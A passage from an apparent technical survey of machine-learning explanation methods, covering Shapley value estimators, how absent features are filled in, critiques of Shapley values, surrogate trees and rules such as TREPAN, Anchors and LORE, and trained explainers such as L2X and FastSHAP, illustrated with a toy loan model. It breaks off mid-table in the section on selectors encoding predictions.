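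The KernelSHAP surrogate matches the model exactly at the baseline and at the input being explained, but it can be wrong in between. For someone with sufficient income and a blemished record, it predicts 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, an approval, while the model's score is 0.3. A Shapley value is a share of a total, so a reader who takes it as the effect of changing one feature will sometimes predict the wrong decision.

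### Getting by with fewer model runs

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's score for every subset of its features. A model with n features has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 8 for the loan model, about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. Most explainers therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

The most direct estimator draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's contribution. It is unbiased but slow. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples, and each model run helps to estimate the values of at most two features. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) describes an alternative that uses every run for every feature, by comparing weighted averages of the scores for sets with and without the feature. However, its noise depends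 on the size of the scores, which is usually much larger than the change from adding one feature.

KernelSHAP also uses every run for every feature, because it solves one regression for all the values at once. In practice it samples the rows of that regression, drawing sets with larger weights more often. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) instead sampled by leverage scores, which measure how much each row matters to the solution. They proved that all sets of the same size have the same leverage, so the sampler can pick a size uniformly at random and then a random set of that size. For n features, a number of runs roughly proportional to n log n guarantees a fit almost as good as the full regression's. On average, their method's error was about half that of KernelSHAP in the SHAP software library.

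Newer estimators replace the linear surrogate with a more flexible one whose Shapley values are still easy to compute. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of features to the regression, which makes it more accurate than KernelSHAP but requires a lot of computation when there are many features. In Regression MSR, Witter and colleagues fit a tree ensemble to the sampled scores, compute the ensemble's Shapley values exactly, and reuse the sample to estimate a correction for the ensemble's errors. The method's errors were up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, though KernelSHAP was more accurate with very few runs.

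Many of these estimators score each sampled set together with its complement, the set of all the other features. The regression above shows why this helps: the copies with only income on and only income off settled the weight of income between them. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove the general fact. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the scores of complementary sets, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only those differences. They compared eleven estimators on eight tasks, with about 100 model runs per feature. Four of the results, as average squared errors:

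| Estimator | Language model, 14 features | Crime data, 101 features | Average rank, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 0.00062 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Regression MSR | 0.000031 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

All of these methods set how they sample before computing any scores. ShapleyOG, from November 2026, chooses each new pair of sets using the scores so far. It keeps a statistical model of the scores not yet computed and picks the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, tested it on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 features. Averaged over the 14 tasks with the full range of budgets, it had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 runs, and it reached OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as about half the runs. Choosing the pairs for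 8,192 runs takes around a quarter of an hour on the larger tasks. OddSHAP therefore reaches a given accuracy sooner when a model run takes a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG is faster when a run takes a tenth of a second or more. On a few tasks with at most 20 features, other estimators beat ShapleyOG, and Rundel and colleagues do not know why.

These rankings may favor estimators that fit trees, because testing an estimator requires exact values, and for models with many features those are easiest to get from tree ensembles. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computed exact values for neural networks on datasets where this had been infeasible. Leverage SHAP again beat KernelSHAP, but the accuracy of the tree-based version of Regression MSR varied widely across datasets. A lender that has to explain every decision could instead train a network to output the values directly, as FastSHAP does.

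### Exact values for trees

Shapley values for decision trees can be computed without sampling. To score a set S, TreeSHAP sends the applicant down the tree. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the applicant's own value. At a split on a feature outside S, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Doing this separately for every S would again take exponential time, so TreeSHAP handles all the sets in one pass by tracking what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. Shapley values are linear, so the values for an ensemble are the sums of the values for its trees. The running time for T trees with L leaves and depth D grows as T·L·D². In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

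*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) made the calculation faster by rewriting the average over orders as an average over a probability p. Suppose that every feature except income is present with probability p. In the loan model, income's expected contribution is then 0.2 + 0.4p. LIME's weight for income has the same formula, with the kernel width setting a single value of p between one half and 1. The Shapley value averages over all values of p from 0 to 1, which gives 0.4. For a tree, the expected contribution is a polynomial in p, and evaluating it at eight fixed points was enough to get the average to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The new method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, and XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles, has adopted it.

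Once Shapley values took little compute, it became common to calculate them for a whole dataset and rank the features by their average absolute Shapley value. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, warn against using such a ranking to infer whether raising a feature increases or lowers the model's output. If the output depends on the square of a feature that is spread evenly around zero, the feature can rank first even though raising it increases the output for half the cases and lowers it for the other half.

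### What to put in place of an absent feature

The axioms determine how to divide the scores v(S), but not how to compute them when some features are absent. Two people who accept all four axioms can therefore get different values from the same model.

Suppose that sufficient income and a clean record always coincided among past applicants: half had both and half had neither. Tenure was unrelated to either. A rival lender uses the model 0.1 + 0.7·I, which ignores the record. The two models give every real applicant the same score, 0.8 or 0.1. For the approved applicant, three ways of filling in absent features give these values:

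| Absent features take | Original model: income, record | Income-only model: income, record |
|---|---|---|
| the value 0 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.70, 0 |
| values drawn from all applicants | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.35, 0 |
| values drawn from applicants who match on the known features | 0.175, 0.175 | 0.175, 0.175 |

The last row uses conditional filling. With nothing known, the average score is 0.45. Learning that income is sufficient also reveals that the record is clean, so the expected score rises to 0.8, and learning the record afterwards doesn't change it. Whichever of the two comes first gets 0.35 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.175. The record gets credit even if the model never uses it. This does not break the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns the scores v(S), which do change when the record becomes known.

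The first two rows distinguish the models, but the difference between 0.40 and 0.70 for income comes entirely from how the models score applicants with just one of the two features, and no such applicants exist. Using them seems acceptable if the question is what the lender's formula does, and the loan-default experiment by Chen and colleagues suggested the same. They also see a use for conditional filling in credit, because it can show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, such as race, that the lender left out. A plain analysis of correlations can show this too.

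Conditional filling is also much harder to carry out. For every set of known features, it needs the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, and nobody knows these distributions. Researchers have assumed the data are normally distributed or trained another model to fill in the absent features, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tables. Errors in this step carry over into the explanation. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found the results highly sensitive to sparse data.

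The software does not always compute SHAP values as they are defined. Lundberg and Lee define them with conditional filling, but KernelSHAP draws the absent features as if they were independent of the known ones, as in the second row of the table. TreeSHAP has a setting for each kind of filling, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the two settings disagree whenever features are correlated. The more popular setting, which uses the counts of training cases at each split, only approximates conditional filling. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that it can give different explanations for two trees that compute the same function.

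### The dilemma of Kumar and colleagues

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that neither option is acceptable. With conditional filling, the values depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose that in the original loan model, income and repayment record are independent and half of all applicants have each. The approved applicant's income gets 0.25 and the record 0.20. If the lender's file also contains a duplicate of the record column, no prediction changes, but income gets 0.27 and each copy of the record gets 0.09. The record's total falls from 0.20 to 0.18, and anyone who reads the list line by line will think it matters far less than income. Kumar and colleagues are concerned about cases where one column is a sensitive feature and the other a harmless-looking stand-in for it,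 because two fairness audits of the same model could then produce different figures.

Frye and colleagues replied in 2019 by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A column copied from the record then gets a value of zero, and the other values don't change. Kumar and colleagues object that this makes the explanation depend on how much the analyst knows about causes. It does, but the analyst at least has to state the causal assumption, whereas a duplicate column can go unnoticed.

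If the explainer ignores correlations instead, it runs the model on off-distribution inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with two measurements and a third feature that is their product, where drawing the third at random produces rows in which it doesn't match the other two. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this problem by building models that discriminated against real people but not on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

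Choosing a method by its purpose, as Chen and colleagues suggest, does not solve the problem of manipulation, because an auditor who wants to know what the lender's model does would choose the method that Slack and colleagues fooled.

### Features that decide the outcome and score zero

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values using a logical definition of relevance. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the prediction and would no longer do so if any value were dropped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can be nonzero for an irrelevant feature, zero for a relevant one, or both for the same prediction. According to *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), for any number of variables, there are yes/no functions for which an irrelevant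 feature outranks a relevant one.

An invented table of interest rates reproduces the worst case. Everyone with sufficient income pays 3 percent. A subsidy lets people with insufficient income and a clean record pay 2 percent, and those with neither pay 6 percent. All four combinations of income and record are equally common. For an applicant with sufficient income and a clean record, income alone guarantees the 3 percent rate, so the record is irrelevant.

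The average rate is 3.5 percent when neither feature is known. Knowing only the income brings it to 3, knowing only the record brings it to 2.5, and knowing both brings it to 3. Income therefore contributes −0.5 when it comes first and +0.5 when it comes second, an average of zero. The record contributes −1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, an average of −0.5. Income gets no credit even though it determined the rate, and the record gets all the credit even though it made no difference.

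The arithmetic is right, so the dispute is about what the number ought to mean. A defender of Shapley values can say that the record lowers the expected rate for someone whose income is unknown. This defence makes the milder failures look reasonable. In the original loan model, a blemished record alone guarantees refusal, so the refused applicant's sufficient income is irrelevant by the strict definition. Yet if all combinations are equally common, the Shapley values for the yes/no decision are +0.125 for income and −0.375 for the record, and most people would agree that the income counted in the applicant's favour. The defence is weaker for the rate table, where income gets zero only because two opposite contributions cancel. A customer who sees the zero will conclude that the lender ignored income.

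The critics have changed their explanation of the problem. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept fundamentally flawed and suggested that the average includes sets of features that should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames the choice of v(S) and keeps Shapley's formula. For the corrected scores, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a v that gives a feature a score of 0 if and only if the feature is irrelevant. The corrected scores should also work for predictions that are not numbers. Ordinary Shapley values depend on the predicted numbers. If the highest rate in the table were 7 percent instead of 6, income would get −0.125 instead of 0, although the rules for this applicant would be the same.

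One v that meets the requirement is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Income then scores 1 and the record 0 for the customer paying 3 percent, and these scores are reversed for the refused loan applicant. The approved applicant needed both, so each scores one half.

These scores meet the objection, but they no longer show whether a feature counted for or against the applicant, or by how much. They are also at least as hard to compute as the exact values they replace, because checking that a set of features guarantees a prediction means ruling out every exception. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes simple changes to the SHAP software that need less computation but provide only some of the required properties.

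## Trees and rules that imitate a model

A set of feature values that guarantees a prediction is a rule, and several explainers output rules directly. Some explain a single decision, and others, called global surrogates, imitate the whole model with a decision tree or a list of rules.

To build a global surrogate, an analyst collects inputs, replaces their true outcomes with the model's predictions and fits a small tree to these labels. The analyst then reports how often the tree and the model agree on inputs not used to fit the tree. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have sufficient income and 90 percent have a clean repayment record, whatever their income. A tree with a single split, "approve if income is sufficient", agrees with the loan model on 95 percent of decisions. Adding a split on the repayment record raises agreement to 100 percent.

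### Growing a tree from queries

Ordinary tree-growing algorithms divide the training examples at each split, so the lowest splits may be based on only a handful. Because a trained model can label any input, an explainer can create more examples where there are too few. The TREPAN algorithm, from *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996), does this for neural networks and would work for any other classifier.

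TREPAN labels the training data with the network's predictions and starts with a single leaf. It then repeatedly expands the leaf where a split could add the most fidelity, measured as

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Here reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network agree. In the one-split loan tree, the leaf for sufficient income has a reach of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.9, which gives 0.05. The other leaf gives 0 because the tree and the model both predict refusal for everyone there. TREPAN would therefore expand the leaf for sufficient income.

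TREPAN requires a minimum number of examples at a leaf before it chooses a split (1,000 in the experiments). If too few training examples reach the leaf, it generates the rest by drawing a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the leaf. It then runs the network on the generated examples. If the lender had 200 past applicants, about 100 would reach the income leaf, and only 10 of them would have a blemished record. TREPAN would generate 900 more applicants with sufficient income, about 90 of them with blemished records.

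TREPAN's splits can combine several conditions in the form "at least m of these n hold". The search starts from the best single condition and adds others. For the loan model, one split on "at least 2 of sufficient income and clean record" reproduces every decision. TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once at least 95 percent of the inputs there get the same class, with 95 percent confidence. The tree also stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 splits.

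They compared the extracted trees with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned from the true outcomes:

| Data | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits, TREPAN | Splits, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
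| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

Trees that imitated the network were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The split counts make TREPAN's trees look somewhat simpler than they are, because a single TREPAN split can list several conditions.

TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it ignores correlations between features. If sufficient income and a clean record always occurred together among real applicants, TREPAN would still generate applicants with only one of the two and fit part of the tree to these unrealistic applicants.

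Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, reduce this problem by first describing the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Features are independent within a cluster, but the positions of the clusters capture some of the correlation between features. To split a leaf, the algorithm calculates how much of each cluster satisfies the leaf's conditions, picks a cluster with probability proportional to that amount, and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve within the leaf's limits. Every draw therefore lands in the leaf, whereas an older method draws from the whole distribution and discards whatever misses the leaf, so it gets few examples deep in the tree. The algorithm then labels the new inputs with the model and looks for the split that best separates the classes.

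As the number of samples grows, the tree provably converges to the one that the same procedure would grow from unlimited data, but this does not guarantee high fidelity. In all twelve comparisons, the trees had higher fidelity than those grown by CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm. For a random forest on prostate cancer data, the F1 score against the forest's predictions (1 means perfect agreement) was 0.900, compared with 0.818 for CART. Some gains were small, such as 0.970 against 0.967 for a forest on skin disease data.

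A 31-node tree extracted from a random forest for diabetes risk showed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted lower risk for those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. Bastani and colleagues confirmed this effect in both the forest and the data. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who may have advised them on prevention. None of these diagnoses was among the forest's top 40 features in a standard importance ranking, because the effect exists only in that subgroup. The forest was a weak predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true outcomes, so the tree is more useful for finding the forest's faults than for learning about diabetes.

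### Fidelity at the price of length

More recently, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used a language model to build surrogates. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. It chose which queries to run and wrote each surrogate as a formula made of straight lines, bends and products of two features. On patients from a later period, the formulas explained on average 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9 percent for surrogates that an analyst fitted. The formulas did worst on neural networks, where they explained 94.1 percent.

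The median formula had 128 terms and the analyst's had 42. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not read such a formula at a glance, though a program can test it. A 128-term formula is hardly an explanation in the ordinary sense, but a shorter one would be less faithful to the model.

### What average fidelity hides

The one-split loan tree agrees with 95 percent of the model's decisions but disagrees with the model for every applicant who has sufficient income and a blemished record. Its fidelity is 100 percent for applicants with clean records and 50 percent for those with blemished ones. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) proposes reporting the gap between average fidelity and fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity, which here is 45 points. The gap depends on which groups someone chooses to compare. If tenure is unrelated to the other features, comparing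 applicants with long and short tenure shows no gap.

Changing the measure does not solve this. Kim and colleagues fit a linear surrogate to the model's scores and report the share of variation it explains and how much its coefficients change when they resample the data. For the loan model, the best linear surrogate explains 96 percent of the variation, but it is off by 0.02 for every applicant with a clean record and 0.18 for every applicant with a blemished one. Resampling would not reveal this because the same error would recur each time.

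A surrogate may miss the behaviour that was the reason for using a complex model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that surrogates with high fidelity to a neural network can fail to reproduce its advantage over simpler models. In several cases they predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. TREPAN's trees did better than that, so imitation can help or hurt accuracy, and readers can't tell which from the fidelity figure alone.

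Many different surrogates can have nearly the same average fidelity, so someone can choose a misleading one. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that searches for rule lists that closely imitate an unfair model but look considerably fairer than it. A company could publish such a list with an accurate and high fidelity figure.

More data will not necessarily reveal the affected group either. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) develops an algorithm related to TREPAN that estimates how many examples and splits it needs for a statistical guarantee on the tree's error. That guarantee also applies to average error, so all the remaining errors can fall in one small group.

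A targeted search has a better chance. Liu and Yang planted a flaw in 24 of their 32 models, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra was told what kinds of problem to look for and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. In one model, all three runs found a flaw that changed predictions by a large amount but for only 1 percent of patients. The three misses were all on another model, where a milder reversal affected 18 percent of patients. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, which suggests that an auditor who knows what to look for may not need a language model. The language model's reports also needed checking, because 15 percent of the checkable ones described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model being examined.

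### Anchors: rules with a stated range

Another response is to explain less of the model at a time. As *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) points out, a surrogate of a given complexity can reach higher fidelity if it only describes a well-chosen region. LIME describes one region at a time but doesn't clearly define it, so a reader who learns that "not" counted in favour of one film review cannot tell whether it will do so in the next.

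Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replace LIME's weights with a rule that includes its own range. An anchor is a set of conditions that the explained input satisfies and that nearly fixes the prediction. Its precision is the probability that a randomly altered input gets the same prediction, provided that it still meets the conditions. Precision has to reach a threshold τ, which they set at 0.95. The algorithm can only estimate it from samples, so the formal requirement is

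P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ = 0.05. Among the rules that qualify, the algorithm prefers the one with the largest coverage, which is the share of altered inputs that meet its conditions.

There are too many possible rules to test them all, so the search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. To compare candidates with few model runs, it treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machine in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play draws one altered input that satisfies the rule and checks whether the prediction stays the same. At each step the algorithm plays the rule with the highest estimated precision and, among the other rules, the one with the highest upper confidence limit. It stops once the second rule's upper limit is at most 0.1 above the first rule's lower limit. The full version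 keeps the ten best rules at each length, so it can recover from an early mistake.

For an approved loan applicant, the rule "sufficient income" has a precision of 90 percent, which is below the required threshold. Adding "clean record" raises the precision to 100 percent, with a coverage of 45 percent. If the threshold were 85 percent, the search would return "sufficient income" alone because it covers more applicants, and the rule would again be wrong for every applicant it covers who has a blemished record. The guarantee is therefore still an average, but the reader can see which applicants it is averaged over.

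On three tabular datasets with three models each, the anchors' average precision on new cases was between 93.4 and 99.7 percent, compared with 65.7 to 81.0 percent when LIME's weights were applied to every new case. However, a typical anchor covered only 1.1 to 28.6 percent of cases. A well-chosen set of anchors can cover more. For one model that predicted re-arrest, ten anchors chosen for little overlap covered about half of the cases.

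The rules for inputs near the model's decision boundary are long. When a model gave one person a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor for that prediction listed nine of the twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's weights may give more insight in such cases. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same new case, although the high precision threshold makes this unlikely.

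### LORE: a rule and its alternatives

An anchor gives conditions under which a prediction stays the same, but a refused applicant may want to know what would change it. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a method that gives both.

It begins by generating a neighbourhood of about 1,000 artificial cases with a genetic algorithm. All the cases start as copies of the applicant. Half evolve towards cases close to the applicant that get the same decision, and half towards close cases that get the opposite decision. Over ten generations, the algorithm swaps feature values between cases, replaces some with random values, and favours the cases with the highest fitness. A case scores 1 if it gets its half's target decision, plus 1 minus its distance from the applicant, and loses 1 if it is identical to the applicant.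 This places many cases near the model's decision boundary, where LIME's random sampling may place few.

LORE then fits a decision tree to these cases. The applicant's path through the tree becomes the rule. Every path to the opposite decision is a possible counterfactual rule, and LORE keeps those with the fewest conditions that the applicant fails to meet. In an example from the paper, the rule for refusing a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is "age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900". Either an income above 900 or a different job would alone reverse the decision.

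Across three datasets and several models, the tree gave the case being explained the same decision as the model 96 percent of the time. But when Guidotti and colleagues built new cases from the counterfactual rules, the model agreed with the tree on only about 59 percent of them, so roughly two in five of the proposed changes would not have changed the model's decision. Other ways of generating the neighbourhood did worse, at 35 to 50 percent. LORE's proposed changes probably fail because they move a feature only just past the tree's split point, where a slightly misplaced boundary matters most. A lender should run the model on any proposed change before telling an applicant about it.

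Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2021), who propose a rival method in *ReLAX*, add that LORE's genetic search may be infeasible with many features and that its tree may overfit the neighbourhood. They also object that LORE ignores whether a person can act on its advice. For example, it could recommend that someone lower their age.

### Wrong ten percent of the time

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate's explanations must sometimes be wrong, because a surrogate that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a reader who can't tell which explanations are wrong can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

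Some surrogates match the original model exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 method that turns any random forest or boosted ensemble into the smallest single tree with identical predictions. However, even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The smallest exact tree may also be too large to read. If it is small enough to read, Rudin's argument applies in full, and the lender could use the tree instead of the ensemble.

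Anyone who can query the model can find out where the surrogate fails, so the claim about the other 10 percent is weaker than it looks. The lender can run both the model and the surrogate on each applicant and withhold the surrogate's explanation when they disagree. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. The one-split loan tree, for example, could come with the note "valid only for applicants with a clean record", and it would then match the model for every applicant it covers.

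Even when a surrogate makes the same decisions as the model, it may make them for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with it, and that a linear model could not settle the question because COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. Reporting where the surrogate's predictions fail would not have shown whether COMPAS itself depends on race.

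The note also does little for people in the flagged region, who in the loan example are the applicants with blemished records. The model refuses all of them, although half have sufficient income. Withholding the tree's answer avoids giving that half a wrong explanation, but it leaves the whole group without any explanation. An anchor can provide one here, because the rule "if the record is not clean, the model refuses" has no exceptions.

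## Explainers trained to select or score features

LIME, KernelSHAP and Anchors compute each applicant's explanation from scratch, which takes hundreds or thousands of extra model runs. An amortized explainer is a separate model, usually a neural network, that is trained in advance on many inputs and then produces each explanation in a single pass. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) timed several methods on 10,000 inputs and found that their trained explainer, L2X, was much faster than LIME or KernelSHAP, even including training time. For only a few dozen cases, training would probably take more time than it saved.

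### What a selector learns from

Most of these explainers are selectors. A selector takes in the whole input and returns a probability of showing each feature. A random draw from these probabilities gives a mask s, which has a 1 for each feature shown and a 0 for each one hidden. A second network, the predictor, receives the features shown, usually with a marker in place of each hidden one, and predicts the target y. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

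log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ·|s|

Here m(x, s) is the masked input, q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct target, |s| is the number of features shown and λ is the penalty for each feature shown. The first term is 0 when q = 1 and about −0.1 when q = 0.9. At λ = 0.1, an extra feature that raises q from 0.9 to 1 therefore improves the first term by about as much as it adds to the penalty. L2X has no penalty and instead fixes the number of features at k.

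The predictor's training targets determine what the explanation is about. L2X is a post-hoc explainer because its predictor is trained to reproduce a finished model's outputs. The selector INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) trains its predictor on the true outcomes, so Covert and colleagues regard that predictor as the model being explained. INVASE would explain a lender's model if its predictor were trained on the lender's decisions instead.

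Chen, Song and colleagues derive L2X's objective from mutual information, which measures how much the selected features reduce uncertainty about the model's output. Computing it exactly requires the model's average output given only those features, which is unknown. The log-likelihood of any predictor gives a lower bound, which is exact when the predictor matches that average. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that L2X's objective is also a lower bound on an ordinary statistical likelihood.

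### Training through a yes-or-no choice

The predictor trains like any other network, but the selector is harder to train because its mask either shows or hides each feature. There are usually too many possible masks to try them all for every input. A small change in the selector's weights usually leaves the sampled mask unchanged, so the predictor's error provides no useful gradient for training the selector.

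L2X gets around this by making the choice almost yes-or-no during training. To pick one feature, it adds random noise to the logarithm of each feature's probability pᵢ, divides by a temperature τ and converts the results into shares that add up to 1:

cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The noise is G = −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, feature i gets the largest share with probability exactly pᵢ. Suppose the selector gives income, record and tenure probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their noise values are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3. At a temperature of 1, the shares are 0.45, 0.49 and 0.06. At L2X's temperature of 0.1, they are 0.32, 0.68 and 0.00, which is closer to a clear choice of the record.

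To select k features, L2X repeats the draw k times and multiplies each feature by its largest share across the draws. The shares change smoothly with the probabilities, so ordinary gradient training works for both networks. After training, L2X drops the noise and shows the k features with the highest weights.

INVASE keeps the choice discrete and treats it as a reinforcement-learning problem with one step. The input is the state, the mask is the action and the objective above is the reward. INVASE draws yes or no separately for each feature, so the number shown can vary between inputs. It then changes the selector's weights in proportion to

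reward × slope of log(probability of the drawn mask)

This is a score-function gradient. It needs the slope of the selector's own probabilities, which is easy to compute, and none from the predictor.

The update is correct on average but noisy. Some inputs are hard to predict whichever features the selector shows, so every mask drawn for them would get a low reward. INVASE therefore trains a third network, called the control or baseline network, on the full input and subtracts its log-likelihood from the reward. If the predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and the baseline network gives it 0.55, the reward before the penalty is −0.10 instead of −0.69. The subtracted amount does not depend on the mask, so it reduces the noise without changing the average update. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) uses standard reinforcement learning terms, calling the selector the actor and the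 predictor the critic.

Chen, Song and colleagues chose the continuous version because it had been less noisy than score-function gradients in earlier experiments. Its drawback is that the predictor trains on fractions of features but is later used to represent a choice between whole ones. L2X also replaces hidden features with zeros, which creates the same ambiguity as in the loan model.

### FastSHAP: learning to output Shapley values

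A lender that wants a number for every feature can train a network to output Shapley values. The obvious way is to compute the values for thousands of applicants and train on those, but this is the expense that the network is supposed to avoid. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train on KernelSHAP's regression instead. They repeatedly draw an input x and a set of features S, using KernelSHAP's weights for the sets, and penalise

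( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x) )²

The sum runs over the features in S, and φᵢ(x) is the network's value for feature i. The penalty is the squared difference between the amount the set adds to the model's score and the amount implied by the network's values. In its experiments on tabular data, FastSHAP draws 32 to 64 sets per applicant. Unlike KernelSHAP, it can learn from similar applicants.

For the approved applicant in the loan model, suppose that a half-trained network returns 0.5 for income, 0.2 for the record and 0.3 for tenure. These add up to 1.0 instead of 0.7, so FastSHAP subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. This correction provably brings them closer to the true values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0. If the next set contains only tenure, which adds nothing to the score, the gap between tenure's value and its actual contribution is 0.2, so the update lowers that value.

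With enough data and a flexible enough network, the values that minimise the average penalty are the exact Shapley values. On data about news articles, personal incomes and bankruptcies, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model runs per prediction to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's trained network. However, FastSHAP's estimates are harder to check, because running the network again returns the same numbers, whereas a user who doubts a KernelSHAP estimate can draw more samples. For an unusual applicant, only a comparison with a slower method would reveal a large error.

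FastSHAP also has to fill in absent features. By default, it gets v(S) from a second network trained to reproduce the model's output from inputs with random features hidden. This approximates conditional filling, but FastSHAP also works with other filling methods. In an experiment on bank-marketing data, it was accurate with all three methods tested.

### How a selection can give away the answer

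Early results for selectors looked excellent. In 2018, Chen, Song and colleagues used L2X to pick ten words from each film review, where the average review had 231. Given only those words, the original model repeated its prediction for over 90 percent of reviews. People who saw the ten words agreed with the model 84.4 percent of the time, slightly more than people who read the whole review. These results don't establish that the model relied on those words, because L2X's selector processes the whole review before it picks any and can therefore pick words that fit a prediction made for other reasons.

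In the loan example, suppose that half of the applicants have sufficient income and half, independently, have a clean record, so the model approves a quarter of them. Tenure is unrelated to either. A selector could show tenure when the model will approve an application and show nothing when it will refuse. The predictor could then match every decision by checking whether tenure is visible, whatever its value, even though the model ignores tenure. This is called encoding, because the selector conveys the prediction through its choice of features rather than their values.

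Training the two networks jointly rewards this solution. The next table gives the objective for four selectors at λ = 0.1, first with the best predictor for each selector and then with a predictor trained only on randomly chosen features.

| What the selector shows | Features shown, on average | Objective, joint training | Objective, random-subset predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and record | 2 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
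| Record, and income only if the record is clean | 1.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Tenure if approved, otherwise nothing | 0.25 | −0.025 | −0.59 |
| Nothing | 0 | −0.56 | −0.56 |

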